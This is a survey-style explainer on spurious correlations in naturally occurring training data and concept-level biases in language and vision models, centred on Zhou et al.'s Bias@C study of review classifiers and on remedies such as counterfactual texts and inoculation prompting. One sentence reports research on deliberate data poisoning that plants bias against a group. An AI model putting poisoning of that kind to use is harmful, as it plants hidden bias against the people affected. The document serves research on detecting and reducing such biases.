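# Spurious correlations in naturally occurring training data and the hidden concept-level biases they produce

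## What spurious correlations, concepts and hidden biases are

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a pattern in the training data that a model uses even though it is not what makes an answer correct. In the standard example, people mostly photograph cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model trained to tell the two animals apart can get nearly all of its training pictures right from the colour of the ground. A model that does this will label a cow on a beach as a camel.

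Regularities of this kind arise unplanned in naturally occurring data, meaning text or images that people produced for their own purposes and someone later collected for training. Some involve a single word, while others involve a concept, a meaning that many different words or images can express, such as food, music or woman. Biases tied to a concept are harder to notice because they appear even on inputs that share no wording with the training data.

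### The cow on the beach

The cow and camel story began as a thought experiment, but it had a real observation behind it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) used the story in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to motivate a new training method, and attributed the imagined failure to selection bias in the pictures. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) had reported the real observation in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, where they showed a commercial image tagger's output for a few photographs of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore".

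To test this on more than a few pictures, Beery and her co-authors also used images from camera traps, which are fixed wildlife cameras triggered by motion. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations in the American Southwest. It got 19% of animal images wrong at those locations and 41% wrong at new ones. The region and the mix of species were much the same, and the main difference was the surroundings.

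Eight years later, the problem is smaller but persists. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of modern vision models on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Every family did 5.4 to 11 percentage points worse on objects shown alongside things they rarely appear with than on the same kinds of objects shown alongside their usual ones. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not narrow it.

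### Correlation and confounding

Two variables correlate when a change in one tends to coincide with a change in the other. One may cause the other, as drought causes poor harvests. The correlation may also be an accident of the sample, or a third variable, called a confounder, may cause both. In the ordinary statistical sense, a spurious correlation is any correlation without a causal link between the two variables.

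Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this with the moon. Its phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so the two correlate. A dam across the bay would change the tide but not the brightness, which shows that neither causes the other. The same test works for the cow, because replacing the grass with sand doesn't change what the animal is.

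In the moon example, the link between tides and moonlight is stable, so someone could predict tides fairly well by measuring moonlight. A correlation that a statistician would call spurious can still be useful, which is one reason machine-learning researchers disagree about what the term should cover.

### A few terms from machine learning

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a language model typically learns to predict the next piece of a text from web-scale data. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Post-training refers to the later phases, including fine-tuning, that teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and behave as intended. In prompting with examples, the user puts a few solved cases into the input and the model continues the pattern without further training.

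Spurious correlations can enter at any of these points. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) distinguish the biases a language model acquires during pretraining from those that fine-tuning on a narrow dataset adds.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word, a text or an image. Similar items, such as "pizza" and "ramen", have embeddings that are close together, so what a model learns about one can carry over to the other. An image-text model learns from captioned images and scores how well a text matches an image. The best known, OpenAI's CLIP, learned from 400 million captioned images. Its training moves each image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its embedding with those of texts such as "a photo of a cow"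 and "a photo of a camel", and picks the closest match.

### Where the regularities in web data come from

People choose what to post on the web, and they write about some subjects more than others. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares the causes of American deaths in 2023 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of deaths from the 15 causes studied but only 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half of the coverage. A language model trained on such pages therefore learns from far more text about killings than about heart disease.

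Besides distorting frequencies, selection can create a correlation between two unrelated properties. Suppose people take 10,000 photographs, of which a fifth show a dog and a fifth show a sunset, independently of each other. People then post half of the photographs that show a dog, a sunset or both, and only 5% of the rest.

| Photograph shows | Taken | Share posted | Posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and sunset | 400 | 50% | 200 |
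| Dog, no sunset | 1,600 | 50% | 800 |
| Sunset, no dog | 1,600 | 50% | 800 |
| Neither | 6,400 | 5% | 320 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 2,120 |

Of the photographs taken, 20% show a sunset, whether or not they show a dog. Of the photographs posted, 20% of those with a dog show a sunset (200 of 1,000), compared with 71% of those without a dog (800 of 1,120). A model trained only on the posted photographs will learn that a dog is strong evidence against a sunset, even though the two are related only because both affected the chance of a photograph being posted. Statisticians call a variable that depends on two others in this way a collider, and Gui and Ji argue that the same mechanism operates in text. They say the events a question mentions and the logic needed to answer it start out independent but become correlated through the way people collect training text.

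People also leave out what everybody knows. Gordon and Van Durme named this habit "reporting bias" in their 2013 paper *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. In about a trillion words of web text, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. They attribute this to writers trying to be informative and interesting to readers who already know how the world works. A writer will mention that a pencil is blue, but not that it is yellow. They also repeat a story that Cyc, a hand-built database of common knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people it had on record from that time were famous.

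Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, collected human judgements of the colours of 521 common objects. Language models' answers matched the skewed colour mentions in text more closely than they matched the human judgements. Training on images as well reduced this distortion, but it helps less with things that captions rarely mention, such as where one thing is in relation to another. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a set of two billion captioned web images, actually describe this.

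The source of a document can act as a confounder. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model learned to look at a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which is visible in a corner of the image. The token's placement and the rate of pneumonia both differed between hospitals, so the token's position predicted the disease. Websites can confound text data in the same way. *Data Caricatures* (2025) traces the sources of texts in African American Language within C4, a large corpus of web text. Only about 5% of these texts had a known type of site, and most of those came from entertainment sites, with content such as hip-hop lyrics. The full set may have a different mix, but if it is similar, a model will tend to associate the dialect with whatever the lyrics are about.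 A human reader would take the source into account, but standard pretraining treats all documents as equivalent samples, as *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) points out.

Dataset makers then filter the data. The makers of C4 removed every document containing a word from a blocklist that included "sex" and "porn". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces the list to a tool for keeping rude words out of search-engine suggestions. *AboutMe* (2024) tests ten quality and English-language filters on websites whose owners describe themselves. The quality filters removed pages at different rates depending on the owner's occupation, and some filters dropped English pages from countries where English is not the main language.

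Dataset builders usually filter captioned images with CLIP, keeping the image-caption pairs that CLIP scores as a good enough match. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, reran this step on 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%. Captions with the word "technology" or "career" survived more often when they also mentioned men than when they mentioned women. In a subsample of 11,000 images with a single face, a commercial face analyser found 42.1% more male than female faces before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The analyser makes mistakes, and a second method of labelling the faces showed a smaller difference in the same direction. So a filter can strengthen a regularity already in the data, and a filter that is itself a model also passes on what it learned from earlier data.

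### Measuring co-occurrence

Two words, objects or concepts co-occur when they appear in the same sentence, caption, image or document. A raw count of co-occurrences is a poor guide, since common things turn up together all the time by chance. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this. It is the logarithm of how much more often two things appear together than they would if they were independent:

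PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) · p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) is the share of captions that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. Suppose that of 1,000,000 captioned images, 1,000 mention a nurse, 300,000 show a woman and 600 do both. If nurses and women were independent, 30% of the 1,000 nurse images, or 300, would show a woman. The actual number is twice that, and log₂ 2 = 1, so the PMI is 1 bit. Each further doubling adds 1 bit. A PMI of zero means the two are independent, and a negative PMI means they appear together less often than chance would predict. In the example of posted photographs, chance would put a dog and a sunset together in about 472, but the table has only 200, so the PMI is roughly −1.2 bits.

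PMI is unstable when counts are small. Two misspellings that each occur once in the million captions, in the same caption, score almost 20 bits. Pairs that never occur together have no finite score. Normalised PMI partly fixes these problems by dividing PMI by −log₂ p(x, y), which keeps the score between −1 and 1. Nurse and woman score about 0.09. Gairola and colleagues rank pairs of objects by normalised PMI, which puts toaster and microwave near the top and toaster and car near the bottom. They count a pair as typical only if the two objects appear together in at least five images.

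No version of PMI shows why two things are linked. The surplus of women among the nurses would give the same value whether it reflected who works in hospitals, what one stock-photo agency likes to sell, or a filter.

### Words, sentence patterns and concepts

Suppose an employer trains a model on past job applications, and most applicants who mentioned sailing got the job. The model may learn a word-level shortcut that links the string "sailing" to a high score. Deleting the word would then remove the effect. Models can also use properties even more superficial than words as shortcuts. *When Benchmarks Mislead*, a 2026 study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, documents models that relied on text length.

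A syntactic shortcut depends on the grammatical structure of a sentence rather than its words. If successful applicants in the training data tended to open with a subordinate clause, a model could give a higher score to a new applicant who opened the same way but wrote about something else.

A concept-level shortcut is a learned link from a concept to an output that the model applies even to expressions of the concept it never saw with that output. In the sailing example, the model would give a higher score to someone who "crewed a ketch to Madeira" or "spent summers at the regatta", even if neither phrase appeared in any past application. The employer's instructions don't mention boats or family wealth.

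An auditor who searches for a list of words will not find a concept-level correlation. The list might contain "sailing", "yacht" and "boat", but people can always express the same idea in other words, and the training data may contain too few examples of any single phrase to show a pattern. The pattern only becomes visible once someone groups texts by meaning. One recent tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features, many of which a person can name.

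Ordinary testing does not help much either. Developers usually set aside a random fifth of the data as a test set, so, as *When Benchmarks Mislead* points out, a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test pictures show animals in their usual surroundings, and a model gets 98% of those right but only 40% of the other 50. Its overall accuracy is still 95.1%. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, therefore emphasize the worst-group error, which is the error rate for the combination of label and irrelevant attribute that the model handles worst.

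That works only if somebody has already guessed the attribute. CounterAnimal, a test set described in *SwordBench* (2026), shows 45 kinds of animal both in their typical habitats and against uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass. It revealed weaknesses in CLIP models that the standard image collections had not. But someone had to suspect backgrounds before building it, and no such test set exists for a concept that nobody suspects.

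### Neighbouring problems

A model may do badly on a group simply because it has seen few examples of it. Mistakes caused by this shortage need not follow any particular direction, whereas a spurious correlation pushes them one way, as when a model labels cows on sand as camels. More examples of any sort from the group should help with a shortage, but more photos of cows on pasture, however many, will not help the model recognize a cow on a beach. In practice the two problems occur together. Ye and colleagues note that many rules fit a small dataset equally well, and training tends to settle on a simple one, which may be the wrong one.

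A spurious correlation can still be true of the world. Cows do stand on grass, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) attributes many shortcuts to natural relationships like this one. Grass is reasonable evidence for a cow, but problems arise when a model relies on the background instead of the animal. The paper gives the example of a network that may label an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". Models that combine language and vision still make this mistake. *SpurLens* (2025) includes a case in which a model reports a bird where the picture shows only a bird feeder. Across the COCO categories, models falsely reported an object at least five times as often when a cue like the feeder was in the picture. The nurse example is similar, because even in a country where most nurses are women, that fact does not establish which of two people in a given photograph is the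 nurse.

Deliberate poisoning differs in that somebody intends the result, but it can look much the same from outside. In the experiments of *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), for example, models learn bias against a group from training texts even after filters have removed every reference to that group.

### What such biases do to people

Spurious correlations can harm people when a model ranks them, describes them or judges what they write. A search engine or recruiting tool that links "executive" with men puts men at the top of its results. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, which Hong and colleagues review, CLIP chose "executive" or "doctor" more often for images of men than for images of women, and it misclassified images of Black people as non-human more often than images of other groups. Hong and colleagues also review work which found that image generators trained on CLIP-filtered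 data underrepresent marginalised groups.

Judging is perhaps the least visible of these uses, since the people judged seldom learn of it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four filters that remove text before pretraining and three guardrails, which are models that block harmful text while a system is in use. The researchers compared sentences that mention transgender people with sentences that mention cisgender people, all from a pool that at least one filter had already flagged. Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences about transgender people as unsafe and 21.5% of those about cisgender people, while Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% and 43.6%. Two annotators reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That percentage probably overstates the error rate on ordinary text, because the panel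 was small and the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The gap between the two groups of sentences does not depend on the annotators. However, it does not prove a concept-level shortcut, because one of the filters is a plain list of sexual words and the guardrails' verdicts partly follow it.

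## Food, music and style in online reviews: the study by Zhou et al.

Most Yelp reviews that mention food are positive, as are most IMDB film reviews that mention music. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models learn to use such imbalances as shortcuts. Earlier research on text classifiers had mostly examined single words, sentence patterns or demographic groups, partly because few datasets label the concepts in each text. The final version of the paper appeared in August 2024 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

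### Five datasets and fourteen concepts

Four of the datasets consist of reviews, and the model has to predict the reviewer's rating. The fifth, BoolQ, consists of yes/no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Training texts | Test texts | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Shoe | Shoe reviews | 5 | 70,117 | 8,000 | size, colour, style |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2 | 14,956 | 4,000 | acting, comedy, music |
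| Yelp | Business reviews | 2 | 34,184 | 4,000 | food, price, service |
| CeBaB | Restaurant reviews | 5 | 7,350 | 2,000 | service, food, ambiance |
| BoolQ | Questions with passages | 2 | 2,393 | 2,000 | country, history |

People had already labelled the concepts in CeBaB. For the other four datasets, the researchers used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They asked it which concepts each text contained and counted how often each concept came up. From the most frequent concepts, they picked those they judged should not affect the rating or the answer. They then gave GPT-3.5 this short list and five solved examples, and asked which of the concepts appeared in each text. They ran this step twice, with some randomness in the output, and kept only the texts and labels on which both runs agreed.

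To check the labels, Zhou et al. had GPT-3.5 relabel "service" in CeBaB. Its labels matched the human labels 90.4% of the time, while five human annotators agreed with each other 92.9% of the time on average. This is encouraging, but the check covers only one of the fourteen concepts, and service in a restaurant review is probably easier to identify than style in a shoe review. Requiring two passes to agree removes random errors but not those GPT-3.5 makes every time.

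Positive texts outnumber negative ones for ten of the twelve review concepts, all except size in the shoe reviews and service on Yelp. For each concept, the researchers made a second, biased training set by deleting every text that mentions the concept and has the less common label for that concept. In the biased set for food in CeBaB, for example, every review that mentions food is positive, while reviews that don't mention it can be either.

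They then trained one copy of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on the original data and another on the biased data. They repeated this with LLaMA2 7B, a model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. For LLaMA2 they used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

### Bias@C

A model that ignores food should do equally well on reviews with and without it, and this should hold separately for positive and negative reviews. A model that has learned to treat food as a good sign will get more of the positive reviews right when they mention food, and fewer of the negative ones. Zhou and colleagues built their measure, Bias@C, on this contrast. For a concept C and two labels, they compute:

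Δ₁ = accuracy on positive texts with C − accuracy on positive texts without C

Δ₀ = accuracy on negative texts with C − accuracy on negative texts without C

Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀

Suppose a model classifies 97% of positive reviews correctly when they mention food and 93% when they don't. For negative reviews, the figures are 90% and 94%. The differences are +4 and −4 percentage points, so Bias@C is 8. A positive value means the concept biases the model towards the positive label, and a negative value means the opposite.

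Overall accuracy would not reveal this bias. On a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the model in the example gets 93.5% right whether or not the reviews mention food, because the gain on one label cancels the loss on the other.

With five ratings, from 0 to 4, Bias@C is the average of Δᵢ − Δⱼ over the ten pairs in which rating i is higher than rating j. The middle rating cancels out, leaving 0.4(Δ₄ − Δ₀) + 0.2(Δ₃ − Δ₁), so the extreme ratings count twice as much as ratings 1 and 3.

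### What the models learned from fine-tuning

The table gives Bias@C for both models after training on the original and the biased data.

| Concept | Label kept in biased data | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, biased | LLaMA2, original | LLaMA2, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (shoes) | negative | 2.11 | −3.77 | −1.46 | −7.69 |
| Colour (shoes) | positive | 1.38 | 14.99 | 3.87 | 7.93 |
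| Style (shoes) | positive | 11.56 | 13.74 | 16.01 | 17.31 |
| Acting (IMDB) | positive | 3.70 | 8.69 | 3.51 | 4.61 |
| Comedy (IMDB) | positive | 2.51 | 5.14 | 1.23 | 0.40 |
| Music (IMDB) | positive | 12.07 | 8.25 | 5.35 | 6.65 |
| Food (Yelp) | positive | 3.42 | 3.93 | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Service (Yelp) | negative | 2.44 | −3.85 | 1.41 | 1.11 |
| Price (Yelp) | positive | −0.32 | 5.62 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
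| Food (CeBaB) | positive | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
| Service (CeBaB) | positive | −0.34 | 13.06 | −3.44 | 3.12 |
| Ambiance (CeBaB) | positive | −0.90 | 7.02 | 0.41 | 1.35 |
| Country (BoolQ) | no | −1.22 | −18.90 | −9.72 | −9.67 |
| History (BoolQ) | yes | 5.21 | 50.63 | 0.82 | 2.73 |

On the original data, where nobody had planted a bias, DistilBERT's largest biases were 12.07 for music in IMDB and 11.56 for style in the shoe reviews. Researchers use both datasets widely, and the study covered only three common concepts in each.

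Training on biased data usually increased the bias. For food in CeBaB, DistilBERT's Bias@C went from −0.71 to 14.94. Across the twelve review concepts, the average size of Bias@C, ignoring its sign, rose from about 3.5 to 8.6. In 13 of the 14 cases, Bias@C moved towards the label the researchers had kept.

Music is the exception. DistilBERT's bias for this concept fell from 12.07 to 8.25 even though the training data had become more one-sided. Zhou et al. do not explain the drop. Relatively few negative reviews mentioned music to begin with, so deleting them changed the training set less than the deletions for most other concepts did. A fall of almost four points where a rise was expected suggests that chance affects the individual figures by several points.

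The study gives no error bars for the fine-tuned models and does not mention repeated training runs. The number of test reviews also adds uncertainty. If 100 of the IMDB test reviews were negative and mentioned music, and the model got about 85 of them right, the standard error of that accuracy alone would be 3.6 points. Many of the smaller values in the table could therefore be noise, but a jump of 15 points is unlikely to be.

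DistilBERT's average accuracy also fell, from 79.38% to 74.31% on test texts that mention the concept and from 78.08% to 76.56% on texts that don't. Some of this loss may simply be because deleting texts leaves the model with fewer examples to learn from.

LLaMA2 started with about the same average bias on the review concepts as DistilBERT, but training on the biased data raised it only from 3.6 to 4.8. The two models differ most on history in BoolQ, where DistilBERT's bias reached 50.63 and LLaMA2's only 2.73. DistilBERT answered 55% to 61% of the BoolQ questions correctly, not much better than chance. A model that can hardly use the passage can base its answers on little except the topic. The comparison does not prove that larger models are less prone to shortcuts, because LLaMA2 was trained with LoRA, which changes a model less than full fine-tuning does.

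### Biased examples in a prompt

The researchers also tested whether a model picks up a shortcut from examples in its prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 eight labeled examples before each test text. In a biased prompt, the four examples with the concept all had the concept's majority label, and the four without it had the opposite label. In a balanced prompt, both labels were equally common with and without the concept. They ran each test three times with different examples and averaged the results.

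The effect was weaker than in fine-tuning. Over the twelve review concepts, the average absolute value of Bias@C was about 3.6 with balanced prompts and 4.4 with biased ones. Bias@C for the concept "size" fell from 0.95 to −2.64, as expected from negative examples, but for music, food on Yelp and ambiance it moved slightly closer to zero. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a few examples are not enough to create a strong link between a concept and a label.

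Balanced prompts did not remove the bias either, and GPT-3.5 still had a Bias@C of 11.58 for style, 9.46 for colour and 6.40 for music. The researchers regard this as a spurious correlation inside the model and leave the remedy to future work. They did not examine any pretraining data, so they could not trace the correlation to a source.

### Shortcuts and harder reviews

These leftover biases might not be shortcuts. Buyers who like the style of their shoes may say so directly, while dissatisfied buyers may mention style only as a concession, as in "lovely shoes, but they fell apart in a week". Negative reviews that mention style would then be harder for anyone to classify, and Bias@C would be positive even for a model that had learned nothing about style. The measure compares one group of reviews with another, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real difference in difficulty.

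Bias@C for style is similar in three models that learned the task in different ways. It is 11.56 in DistilBERT, 16.01 in LLaMA2 and 11.58 in GPT-3.5, which received only balanced examples. All three may have acquired the same bias in pretraining, but the reviews themselves may also be responsible.

The direction of some biases is also unexpected. Most shoe reviews that mention size are negative, and so are most Yelp reviews that mention service. A shortcut learned from these reviews should give a negative Bias@C, but DistilBERT's values on the original data are 2.11 for size and 2.44 for service.

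Comparing copies of the model trained on original and biased data is much safer, because both are tested on the same reviews and any difference in difficulty affects them equally. The rise of more than 15 points for food in CeBaB is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the figure of 12.07 for music on the original data.

A stricter test is to edit a text and check whether the model's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) did this in *UNMASK* for surface patterns, such as the presence of certain words. They had a language model propose patterns, kept those that correlated with a label, and then had GPT-4o rewrite texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. In natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, BERT relied on nine of ten patterns and its successor RoBERTa on six. One of the ten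 raised the odds of a label tenfold, yet neither model relied on it, so even a strong correlation in the data does not show that a model uses the pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested eight word patterns from IMDB film reviews and five from a second film review dataset, and BERT relied on none of them. The patterns were sentiment words, and replacing them with other words for the same sentiment did not significantly change BERT's predictions. BERT was apparently responding to what the words meant, which a concept-level shortcut also requires. The result comes from a single training run. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that their method handles only patterns that a short computer program can check, so it would miss a shortcut based on a topic such as music.

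### Three remedies

Zhou and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the bias on the eight concepts for which DistilBERT's Bias@C on the original review data was above 1.

To downsample, Zhou et al. deleted texts with the majority label until both labels were equally common among the texts that mention the concept. This discards more data when the concept's labels are more skewed.

For the second remedy, they added counterfactual texts, which change one property of an original text and keep the rest. They took reviews with the minority label that did not mention the concept and asked ChatGPT to insert it without changing the sentiment. A complaint about a zoo, for instance, gained the sentence "The food options consisted of a small cafe with limited choices." This gave the training set more negative reviews that mention food.

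The third method was masking. The researchers took the ten words with the highest PMI for each concept and replaced them with a blank.

| Concept | Original | Downsampling | Counterfactual texts | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (shoes) | 2.11 | 2.25 | 1.20 | 1.88 |
| Colour (shoes) | 1.38 | 2.54 | 2.06 | 5.94 |
| Style (shoes) | 11.56 | 9.79 | 9.16 | 10.29 |
| Acting (IMDB) | 3.70 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 4.75 |
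| Comedy (IMDB) | 2.51 | −0.37 | −0.32 | 1.08 |
| Music (IMDB) | 12.07 | 7.71 | 4.05 | 8.28 |
| Food (Yelp) | 3.42 | −0.88 | 2.86 | 2.02 |
| Service (Yelp) | 2.44 | 1.57 | 0.39 | 1.02 |

Ignoring signs, the average bias was 4.90 originally. It fell to a reported 3.43 after downsampling (the figures in the table average 3.39) and to 2.74 with counterfactual texts. The average for masking, which the paper does not report, is about 4.4. Adding counterfactual texts also raised accuracy on texts that mention the concept from 79.24% to 80.38%, whereas downsampling lowered it for four of the eight concepts.

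All three methods increased the bias for colour, and masking more than quadrupled it. Masking also increased the bias for acting, and downsampling slightly increased it for size. The Bias@C for style remained above 9 with all three methods, which fits the suspicion that part of it comes from the reviews themselves and not from a shortcut.

Much of the average improvement comes from music, the concept whose figure had already moved almost four points in the wrong direction. Without music, the original average is 3.9. It falls to 2.8 after downsampling and 2.6 with counterfactual texts, but stays at 3.9 after masking. Both kinds of rebalancing still help, but the advantage of counterfactual texts over downsampling nearly disappears.

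### Words or concepts?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the masking result that DistilBERT's shortcut involves more than a few words. Hiding ten words linked to a positive rating didn't remove most of the bias, so other expressions of the same concept must have produced much of it.

The choice of words weakens this conclusion. PMI tends to favour rare words, such as "9m" and "8w" in the list for size and "swedish" and "yearround" in the list for style. The size list omits "size" and the style list omits "style", so the models could have relied on a few common words that remained visible.

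LLaMA2's results also look different. Over the ten review concepts tested with that model, the average bias was 4.2 originally, 3.9 after downsampling, 2.9 with counterfactual texts and 3.0 after masking, so masking worked about as well as the best method. For music, masking halved the bias, from 5.35 to 2.68, while downsampling raised it to 8.56 and counterfactual texts to 8.01.

A text classifier can come to rely heavily on a single word. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, filtered Amazon reviews so that every review containing "book" was positive and every review containing "movie" was negative. After training on these reviews, RoBERTa correctly classified 95.7% of test reviews with the same pattern. On unfiltered reviews containing either word, it got only 53.3% right, averaged over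 three training runs.

Zhou et al. also looked at how fine-tuning changed the embeddings. The nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music" before fine-tuning, and "disappointing" and "fooled" afterwards. The researchers scored how much the sentiment of a word's neighbours had changed, and "movie" scored 67.4, while "film" scored 0.03. So a model can learn a shortcut for one word while barely changing how it represents a near-synonym, presumably because "film" still appeared in both positive and negative reviews.

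Zhou and colleagues filtered by concept, so in their biased data every food word appears only in positive reviews. A model trained on this data could learn one link from the concept of food to the positive label, or hundreds of separate links from individual food words. A single link is plausible because words for the same concept have similar embeddings. Showing it directly would require testing the model on reviews whose food words never occurred in training. Zhou and colleagues give a review of a "Thai steak" as an example of this situation, but they don't separate such reviews from the rest of the test data in any of their experiments.

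Chew and colleagues reduced the word-level shortcut by penalising changes to the model's weights, which kept it close to its pretrained state. Accuracy on the difficult reviews rose from 53.3% to 91.3%, compared with 95.6% for a model trained on unfiltered data. Staying close to the pretrained state may also help explain why LLaMA2, which Zhou and colleagues trained with LoRA, was less affected by biased data. The approach assumes that the pretrained model is free of the bias in question, and Chew and colleagues do not address biases from pretraining.

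### Later work on counterfactual texts

The counterfactual method of Zhou and colleagues adds a concept to a review without changing its label. *COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the label and keeps the words suspected of being shortcuts. It trains several classifiers and finds the words that matter most to each. It treats words that matter to most of the classifiers as real evidence for the label, and words that matter to only a few as possible shortcuts. A language model then breaks the text into short subject-predicate-object statements, changes those that contain the real evidence so that the label flips, and writes a new text from the result.

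They tested BERT on IMDB reviews that people had edited by hand to reverse the sentiment. Its accuracy rose from 52.3% to 87.2%. An earlier method of generating counterfactual texts had reached 86.1%, so most of the gain comes from using counterfactual texts at all rather than from the newer method. Jin and colleagues did not test shortcuts for concepts, which they list as future work.

Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, follow up directly on concept shortcuts but object to the cost of generating texts with a large model, so they change the embeddings instead. A small network transforms each embedding until a classifier can no longer identify which concept the text is about, and a second network checks that the original can still be reconstructed, so that other information survives. They report that the F1 score, a standard measure of classification quality, rises by about 10 points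 on IMDB and 2 on Yelp, and that training takes about a tenth as long as it does for methods based on large models.

The method still relies on GPT-4o to label the concept of every review. Kocak and colleagues also used a different test from the earlier one. They trained on the concepts most strongly linked to a label and tested on the most weakly linked, so the gain may partly reflect better transfer to new topics.

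Zhou et al. also argue that some correlations are worth keeping. Most IMDB reviews that GPT-4o labelled as humorous are positive, and psychologists have linked humour to positive emotion. If future reviews follow the same pattern, a model that uses humour as a clue will be right more often. Their method therefore has a setting that can strengthen a shortcut as well as weaken it.

### Changing the instructions or the input

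Another approach keeps the biased examples but changes the accompanying instructions. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, adapted the CeBaB experiment to Llama 3 8B, a newer model. In their training data, every review that mentioned ambiance was rated 3 or 4, and every other review was rated 0 to 2. They reversed this pattern in the test data. During training, they added an instruction to rate reviews higher if they mention ambiance, and they left it out of the test. The idea is that a model explicitly instructed to behave this way during training is less likely to learn to do so by default.

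Averaged over at least ten runs, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased data. Instructions about the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the developer has to know what the correlation is. The prompts also listed the concepts in each review, which made the shortcut unusually easy to learn. However, the method also beat the alternatives in a version of the experiment about food that had no such list.

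A model can also be corrected without retraining. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) edit each input to produce a version for every value of the shortcut, then average the model's predictions across these versions. To apply this to food, suppose 80% of positive training reviews mention food, compared with 50% of negative ones. Under the paper's assumptions, mentioning food multiplies the model's odds that a review is positive by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and not mentioning it multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

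For a review whose other content is evenly balanced, the model gives a 62% chance of a positive verdict if the review mentions food and 29% if it doesn't. The average is 45% whichever version the user submits. This is slightly below the correct answer of 50%, but Matton and colleagues prove that a fixed average of this kind still ranks all texts in the right order.

The researchers tested six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models learned to distinguish attorneys from paralegals using biographies in which gender was a strong clue. The researchers then reversed the link between gender and occupation. They measured the probability that a model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. In one version of the training, a method that chooses between two kinds of average raised this probability from 0.27 to 0.93, close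 to the 0.94 of models trained on balanced data.

The user has to know what the shortcut is, and the edit must change only that. This is fairly easy for names and pronouns, but removing mentions of food from a restaurant review may remove most of the review.

### Biases from pretraining

Rebalancing the fine-tuning data does not change what a model learned earlier. Gui and Ji address both stages with a method they call causality-aware post-training, which they tested on logic and causal reasoning problems. A language model replaces the events in a problem, such as "husbands set the alarm", with symbols, and a program then assigns random letters to the symbols. The researchers fine-tune a model on these abstract versions and convert test problems in the same way. Old associations between the events can no longer help or mislead the model, and the random letters prevent new ones from forming.

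To measure the bias from pretraining, Zhou et al. used PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, and swapped events so that the problems no longer matched common sense. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.25%, although the logic had not changed. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 100 ordinary problems. It got 99.75% of the ordinary test problems right but only 61.5% of the swapped ones. When the training problems used letters instead of events, it got 89% of the ordinary problems and 83.75% of the swapped ones right.

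More data of the same kind did not help ordinary fine-tuning. With 90% of the dataset, its accuracy on the swapped problems was 58%, compared with 91.5% for the version with letters.

The method suits logic problems because the answer does not depend on what the events are. It works less well for reviews. In a complaint about soggy breading, "soggy" both shows that the subject is food and expresses the reviewer's opinion, so replacing it with a letter would remove the evidence of that opinion along with the shortcut.

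## How word counts give a model its concepts

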